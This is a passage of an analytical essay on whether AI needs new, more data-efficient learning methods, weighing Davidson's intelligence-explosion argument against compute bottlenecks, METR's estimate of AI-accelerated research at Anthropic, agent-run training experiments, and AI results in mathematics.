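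Gwern makes a more general objection in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which is that robots have benefited greatly from models trained on text and pictures, whereas training on robot data had not made models better at anything else. If that still holds, models may need physical experience to do physical work, but it may not be what they lack for general intelligence. AMI has explored uses in factories and medicine, but one of its vice-presidents said in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

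### Six billion dollars and no product

Flapping Airplanes is trying to improve data efficiency directly. Brothers Ben and Asher Spector founded the San Francisco company with Aidan Smith in late 2025, and it has no products on sale. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that the company raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion in October, when investors valued it at four times its January valuation.

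*Taking Flight*, by Flapping Airplanes investor Index Ventures, says the founders believe models could be orders of magnitude more data-efficient because people need so little data. *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, by Cahn, another investor, says the company will make bets in many directions and that such research may take five to ten years. Both pieces give reasons to look for a method but don't identify one. Only the company's funding and intentions are public so far, so its valuation reflects how much investors would pay for a breakthrough and doesn't indicate how close anyone is to making it.

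The company is also writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Asher Spector told Bloomberg that getting 10% more out of each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable". That would be an incremental improvement, and it would not reduce the amount of data a model needs.

### Learning on the job

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Rich Sutton propose agents that learn over months or years from the results of their own actions, instead of from human examples or isolated questions. The reward would come from the world, so a health assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep rather than from a person's opinion of its advice.

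Silver and Sutton's evidence comes mostly from games and mathematics. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker. This thousandfold increase in experience required no further human writing, but it relied on a checker that returns results almost at once. A health assistant that tries to improve someone's sleep gets only one result a night. Silver and Sutton's proposal would solve the problem of unrecorded work, since the agent makes its own records, but the agent would still have to wait for results that arrive slowly.

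Continual learning is the more limited aim of letting a model update its parameters after release. If deployed models could keep what they learn, each customer would supply new experience. A million copies working for one hour would together gather about 114 years of experience.

Pooling that experience is difficult. New training tends to overwrite old skills, as when the models trained on artificial patterns forgot them after training on language. A million copies may also learn conflicting lessons from a million employers, and many employers won't want those lessons shared. And because the model keeps learning, its developer can't be sure that safety test results still apply a few days later.

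Researchers have shown parts of the idea on a small scale. Generalist's robots got better at new tasks after ten small updates to their model's parameters. NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a world model, developed with LeCun, that adjusts while it plans if the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected. Both systems adapt to one situation, and neither has been shown to accumulate skills for a year, as an employee does.

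Continual learning might also leave data efficiency unchanged. A model that needs a thousand attempts to learn a task would still need a thousand, but it would make them after deployment, when its mistakes affect customers.

### Two ideas from the brain

Byrnes expects the missing piece to be the learning algorithm, and thinks that engineers who understood the brain's method could build a system that learns new fields as people do, without hundreds of experts writing examples. The human brain is good evidence that a very data-efficient learner can exist, but much weaker evidence about how to build one. Nobody has demonstrated the algorithm Byrnes has in mind.

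Gwern is sceptical that the brain has a secret of this kind, partly because human brains look much like enlarged primate brains. Researchers have also proposed biologically plausible learning rules since 1949, and in Gwern's account none has done better than backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's parameters. There may be no better rule, or neuroscientists may just not have found it. Investors are still interested in brain-inspired AI. Stanciuc mentions Flourish, a startup that was reportedly raising about $500 million for it, though the company's stated aim is to use less energy, not less data.

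Gwern's own proposal keeps existing networks and changes how developers train them. It starts from a result called grokking. When researchers train a small network on arithmetic, it may first memorise every example and fail on almost all new sums. Sometimes, long after it has stopped making errors on the examples, it begins to get new sums right. One explanation is that memorised answers require precise parameter values, while a general rule works across a wider range of values. Disturbing the parameters during training would therefore be likely to disrupt memorised answers but preserve a general rule.

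In an essay, Gwern suggests training an enormous network on a small, varied and carefully filtered collection of data, with very large adjustments to jolt the network. It would be expected to perform badly until late in training and remember few details, which Gwern compares to childhood. Gwern rates the idea as "unlikely" to be right.

Gwern's suggestion to train models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps could at least be tested. One pass over 200 million words with 5 trillion parameters would take about 8 × 10²¹ operations, less than the 1.3 × 10²² that Gundlach and colleagues use as the budget for a notable model in 2023. Fitting that many parameters into a cluster's memory would be awkward, but a large developer could afford a hundred passes.

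The nearest existing evidence is q0, which holds the Slowrun record. It also combines very large models with large adjustments, but much of its data saving came from averaging hundreds of copies. A single model that suddenly improved on unfamiliar problems late in training would be much better evidence for Gwern's view.

### What researchers expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Most of them (76%) thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would lead to artificial general intelligence.

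That result is hard to apply now. The survey came before nearly all the progress of 2025 and 2026, including the steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index. It is also unclear what respondents counted as a current approach. Reasoning models had only just appeared, and a respondent who took scaling to mean larger pre-training runs could have answered "unlikely" and then seen the success of reinforcement learning as confirmation. Many of the developers behind the progress since the survey would agree that scale alone didn't produce it.

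Views expressed in 2026 remain far apart. LeCun considers language models useful but a dead end on the way to real intelligence. Amodei still thinks new methods matter little. Each runs or chairs a company that depends on his view being right. Cahn, who describes a school of thought that puts general intelligence two or three breakthroughs away, has also invested in one of the laboratories looking for them.

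Millidge's view is harder to attribute to self-interest, because it goes against the excitement about recent models. Millidge compared having experts write examples for one skill after another to the expert systems of the 1980s, whose builders tried to program human knowledge rule by rule. Millidge took the need for so much of this work as a sign that models still lack the core of learning, and shifted towards expecting general intelligence later. But in the same essay, Millidge saw signs that new algorithms were beginning to contribute more than they had between 2022 and 2024: laboratories were adopting larger changes to their models' designs, and a new optimiser, Muon, was starting to replace the old standard.

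## Could automated AI research find the new methods itself?

During 2026, AI systems probably helped one leading laboratory double its pace of progress, and in small experiments they cut the text needed to train a language model by a factor of 2.6. Both results come from doing familiar kinds of research faster. To get past the shortage of data, automated researchers would have to find a learning method that nobody has described yet and that also works outside the data centre.

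In his Forethought article of September 2026, Davidson explains how that could happen. His argument has six steps:

1. Using present methods, developers build AI that is as good as people at AI research.
2. Most AI research takes place on computers, so automated researchers rarely have to wait for the outside world.
3. They improve AI software at an accelerating pace on a roughly fixed stock of chips.
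4. One of their improvements is a learning method at least as data-efficient as human learning.
5. That method also works for jobs outside the data centre.
6. AI then learns those jobs from a few months of recordings.

Davidson dates the start of the explosion to when a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. He guesses that the AI systems and researchers together would then make perhaps ten times as much progress as the researchers alone, because each is good at things the other does badly.

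Step 2 is largely right about data. A laboratory can test a thousand training methods on the same text, so more experiments don't require more data. But experiments take time, and some have to follow others. Fifty rounds of one-day experiments take seven weeks, while fifty rounds of three-month training runs take more than twelve years. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI, in *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. Automated research therefore avoids long real-world delays only if quick, small experiments predict the results of large ones. They don't always do so. For example, the artificial patterns that helped small models stopped helping at a billion tokens.

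For step 4, Davidson sees four possible routes. Researchers might find a better way to train models from scratch, though he isn't sure this would match human data efficiency. They might extend in-context learning so that a model builds up new concepts as it works, in a form richer than words. They might get more out of synthetic data, or use a huge number of automated researchers to search for an entirely new approach. He expects some combination to work, but his forecast that AI would find it within an explosion lasting about a year is a judgement.

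### Do learning algorithms carry over to new fields?

The argument depends most on step 5. Trained networks often do badly outside the field they were trained in, so sceptics expect a system developed on code and mathematics to be useless in a factory. Davidson replies that they are confusing a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can train one network for chess and another for Go. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, the human brain can learn string theory even though it evolved among hunters on the savannah.

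Each of these successes supports a weaker claim than the one Davidson needs. AlphaZero's games all have two players, complete information and exact rules that a computer can apply, so chess is much closer to Go than programming is to running a restaurant. AlphaZero could also play as many games as it needed, so its success is weak evidence about learning from scarce data.

The Transformer spread to very different fields, but it did not become data-efficient in them. When Google researchers applied it to images in 2020, it did slightly worse than older image networks when trained on about a million pictures, and overtook them only when trained on far more. Davidson's argument depends on an algorithm that needs little data in one field and still needs little when applied to another.

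The brain fits that description, which makes it the best of his three cases. But evolution selected brains for how well they worked in the physical world, and the skill then carried over to abstract subjects. An algorithm developed in a data centre would have to carry its skill over from abstract subjects to the physical world. People also invented accountancy and string theory, and a subject that human brains could not learn would never have become a profession.

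A fairer test would try one algorithm on tasks chosen in advance. The 26 Atari games come close to this. EfficientZero V2 was far more data-efficient than a person on some of them and far less on others, even though all are old video games.

Besides citing past cases, Davidson argues that a company can test its algorithms for transfer and discard those that fail, whereas evolution never tested whether the brain would be good at mathematics. The company could develop a method on programming and mathematics, then try it on the game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software, a government's convoluted IT systems and a few real-world tasks, and repeat this until something works on all of them. This is a sensible way to measure whether data efficiency transfers rather than assume it does. It also means the research would depend a little on testing in the outside world.

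### How would they know that a method is better?

Reed doubts that this procedure can work from inside a data centre. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, he asks how automated researchers could tell which of two algorithms for learning on the job is better if they have no varied set of real problems to try them on. Evolution had such a set. He expects that researchers without one will produce a method that is excellent at their own tests.

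However, testing may require only a small number of real problems. Suppose researchers test each of ten candidate methods on twenty physical jobs, with a week of practice per job. That takes 200 robots for a week. If they use the results of each round to design ten better candidates, twenty rounds would take about five months. This is expensive, but a large AI company could afford it, and it is far less work than collecting millions of examples for every job in the economy.

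Reed's question is harder to answer for jobs whose results arrive slowly. A week of practice can show whether a robot has learned to pack aprons, but not whether a system would learn to run a hospital well over five years. Researchers who select methods on week-long tests will tend to get methods that are good at week-long tasks. They would have to wait for the slower results or hope that learning from them works in much the same way.

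Reed told the publication Transformer that he suspects automated researchers will be worst at inventing paradigms. This fits his wider view that AI gets good at what it can practise. A model can practise debugging on millions of programs, but the history of AI contains only a few changes as large as the transformer architecture, too few to make ten thousand realistic practice tasks from.

### The paradigm tax

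Davidson raises a related problem himself. Today's models understand the Transformer because they were trained on millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs about it. When an AI system invents a replacement, nobody will have written any of that material about it. AI might then match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on the methods it invents, a loss of ability Davidson calls the "paradigm tax".

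The inventor could write a paper and add it to the next model's training text, but present models don't learn a subject deeply from one paper. Even people need time to understand a new idea. Davidson notes that physicists understand general relativity far better now than Einstein did in 1917. Models would have the same trouble learning new programming languages and new ways of organising research, which would also make many of today's practice environments outdated.

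Developers could teach models a new method by having AI write a large and varied set of examples that use it. This takes computing power, and text written by AI often teaches models less well than text written by people. Developers could also decide that a promising method isn't worth the effort and keep to familiar ones, which would narrow the search. Teaching models a new method takes this much work because they need so much data to learn anything new. The burden would therefore be heaviest during the search for a data-efficient method and fall away once somebody found one.

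Davidson expects this to slow the explosion but not stop it. He estimates that data problems, including both this one and the human-quality ceiling, would probably at most double the time it takes, but he offers no measurement to support this. If he is wrong by a factor of two or three, a forecast of one year becomes several years, which is close to what some sceptics expect.

The tax already seems modest for small inventions. Models can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its manual once, and most new training techniques could be explained in one. The tax would be much higher for a new paradigm that, like the Transformer, took people years of trial and error to learn to use well.

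### How much faster can research go on the same chips?

Ideas about learning need testing, and testing takes chips. If the stock of chips hardly grows, a vast number of automated researchers may end up waiting for a turn. Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that only partly replace each other. Applied to AI research, it gives the speed of software progress, Y, as

Y = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

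Here L is research effort and K is computing power, both set to 1 today, and the two halves give them equal weight. The parameter ρ measures how well one can stand in for the other. When ρ is negative and L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to nothing. With K still at 1, the speed can never exceed

0.5^(1/ρ)

At ρ = −0.4 this is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. Even unlimited superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress less than sixfold. The bound depends heavily on ρ:

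| ρ | Speed with 10 times the research effort | With 1,000 times | With unlimited effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

The first row is Amdahl's law again, with half of the work sped up and the other half unchanged.

Epoch AI took its figure of −0.4 from a study of workers and machines in American manufacturing. Other economic estimates run from −1.2 to −0.15. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons why AI research may be different. The ratio of workers to machines in such studies varies by a factor of about two, while an explosion would multiply research effort many thousands of times. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 0, because firms learn to reorganise around whatever they have plenty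 of, and automated researchers might do that in days.

The factory figures also describe hiring more workers, whereas automated researchers would become smarter and faster too. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how many times faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best one instead of the typical one. Their median answer was six, slightly above the supposed limit on the speedup from unlimited genius.

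Davidson adds that researchers need chips in order to run experiments, and an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets them run twice as many on the same chips. A sceptic might object that only experiments close in size to the largest models count. The number of those has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, and Davidson sees no sign that this slowed software progress. He thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which would put the limit at 32 or higher.

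A commenter found a more basic fault in the formula: it assumes that research effort and computing power are in balance today. Suppose a world had all of today's chips but only one slow researcher, Bob. He could set his own effort to 1, apply the same formula and conclude that unlimited geniuses would work only a few times as fast as he does. But thousands of real researchers obviously work much faster than Bob. The table's accuracy therefore depends on a guess about the current balance between research effort and computing power.

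Even without a fixed limit, the acceleration could fade. Ho and Whitfill look at the returns to research, r. If doubling the research effort multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r, progress feeds on itself when r is above 1 and gradually fizzles out when it is below. From the growth of OpenAI's staff, its computing power and the efficiency of language models, their formula gives

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

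The 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85 are yearly growth rates of software efficiency, computing power and staff, and 0.67 is the estimated weight of computing power in research. Estimates based on counts of published papers are above 1. But all the estimates assume that both computing power and staff grow. For the case where only the number of researchers grows, Ho and Whitfill cut every estimate to about a third of its value, which puts them all below 1. They apply this cut with ρ = 0, where the table shows no limit.

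Davidson had written that returns are "comfortably good enough" for an explosion if ρ is 0, so the two analyses disagree about more than one parameter. Ho and Whitfill stress that their data are poor. The data leave out ideas from universities, for instance, and including those would probably raise r. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving different researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing what the researchers discover. Davidson put the chance of an explosion at 10% to 40%, where an explosion means at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective computing power within a year on existing hardware.

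In his later article, Davidson concedes that scarce chips could block an explosion in another way. Some inventions help more as a developer uses more computing power, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer when they reconstructed past progress. If the stock of chips were fixed, the value of these inventions would stop growing.

Finding one good learning method doesn't require an explosion, though. Sceptics allow five or twenty years for new paradigms. If all of that time were research that could speed up 5.7-fold, five years would shrink to less than one, and twenty to three and a half. The computing-power objection is therefore much stronger against superintelligence within months than against a breakthrough in data efficiency within a few years. Testing whether a model learns well from 100 million words also takes fairly little computing power, unless the method needs hundreds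 of passes or copies, as q0 does.

### What sped up at Anthropic

The best evidence on real research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

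The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the test results, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working. Progress comes from both better software and more computing power for training, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If research effort and experiments matter equally and ρ is 0, research effort must have grown by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises the figure to around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain from using internal models.

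These numbers can't yet settle the argument about chips. With ten times the effort, the formula predicts a speed of 3.2 at ρ = 0 and 2.4 at ρ = −0.4. Only the second is within Cotra's range of two to three, but Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, so the difference means little. The two predictions differ clearly only when research effort has grown a hundredfold or more. However, according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

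We also can't tell from the doubling what the researchers discovered. METR's published measurement uses an internal version of an index that Epoch AI built from many tests of ability. A model scores higher on such tests if it has a better learning method, or if AI agents have built thousands of new practice environments for it. Building environments would be faster incremental improvement, and the model would still need as much data as before to learn a job that nobody has recorded.

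### A measured gain in data efficiency

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured data efficiency directly in *Auto-Research Arena*. They gave AI agents a program that trains a language model of 50 million parameters in ten minutes on one chip, and set them nine goals, such as using less memory or fewer tokens. For each goal, an agent could run 100 experiments and change the model's design and training, as long as the model still predicted unseen text well enough.

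The original program used 399 million tokens. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got the best result, reducing this to 152 million, and the best result with GPT-6 Astra was 160 million. A conventional tuning program that could adjust only a fixed list of settings reduced it only to 388 million, so the agents must have done more than tune. The 2.6-fold saving is impressive for a hundred ten-minute runs, which take about 17 hours.

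The saving in tokens shrank when Chen and colleagues ran one of the token-saving programs for an hour instead of ten minutes. After half an hour, it had used 1.0 billion tokens to reach a quality that took the original 1.77 billion, a saving of 43%. By the end of the hour, the original was ahead. The agent had chosen a schedule that makes the adjustments to the parameters very small after a while, which works well in a short run but limits progress in a long one. The experiments also drew on a pool of only about 631 million tokens and counted every repeat. By a billion tokens, training is repeating text, so the 43% saving is partly a saving of computing power rather than data.

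The discoveries were more useful when other agents could build on them. Chen and colleagues collected them in a library and had an agent use it to design a model for hour-long runs. On the same amount of data, this model's training loss was 2.54, compared with 2.68 for the original. This suggests that AI systems can use recent discoveries without the many tutorials they would need under the paradigm tax.

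But many of the ideas resembled published research. For example, agents trying to save parameters found that a model can pass text through the same layers repeatedly, and that it helps to adjust the strength of each pass separately. Human researchers had been working on both ideas. The agents often arrived at a different mechanism, so they weren't just copying, but the models had already learned a great deal about this kind of problem from human writing.

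The experiment could hardly have produced a new paradigm. Ten-minute runs favour ideas that help immediately, so an approach that starts badly but improves with scale would lose. The agents also had to use a fixed collection of text, so they could not search for better data, which may account for much of past progress. Within those limits, they quickly found the same kind of fixed-factor efficiency gains that people find.

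### Invention in mathematics

Mathematics gives better evidence that AI can produce ideas that people have not had. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem of all.

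Counterexamples, which a fast searcher can find without much insight, are a minority of AI's mathematical results. Among the top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found nearly the same share in 372 results that OpenAI released in October, where 21% were counterexamples and most of the rest were general proofs.

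This weakens Reed's doubt, since people had failed for decades to find some of these proofs. But a famous open problem comes with an exact definition of success. The people who invented the Transformer had no such definition to work from, and researchers looking for a data-efficient learner have only a loose one. Reed could fairly reply that AI has become excellent at solving problems that people had already defined.

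A new learning method can also take more time and money to test than a solution to a mathematical problem. OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly one in eleven, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much, each solved problem cost about $1,000 to $11,000. At that price, ten failures for every success hardly matter, especially when a computer can check the proofs. If one in eleven promising learning methods also worked, but each took a three-month training run to test, a developer who tried them one at a time might need almost three years to find one that worked.
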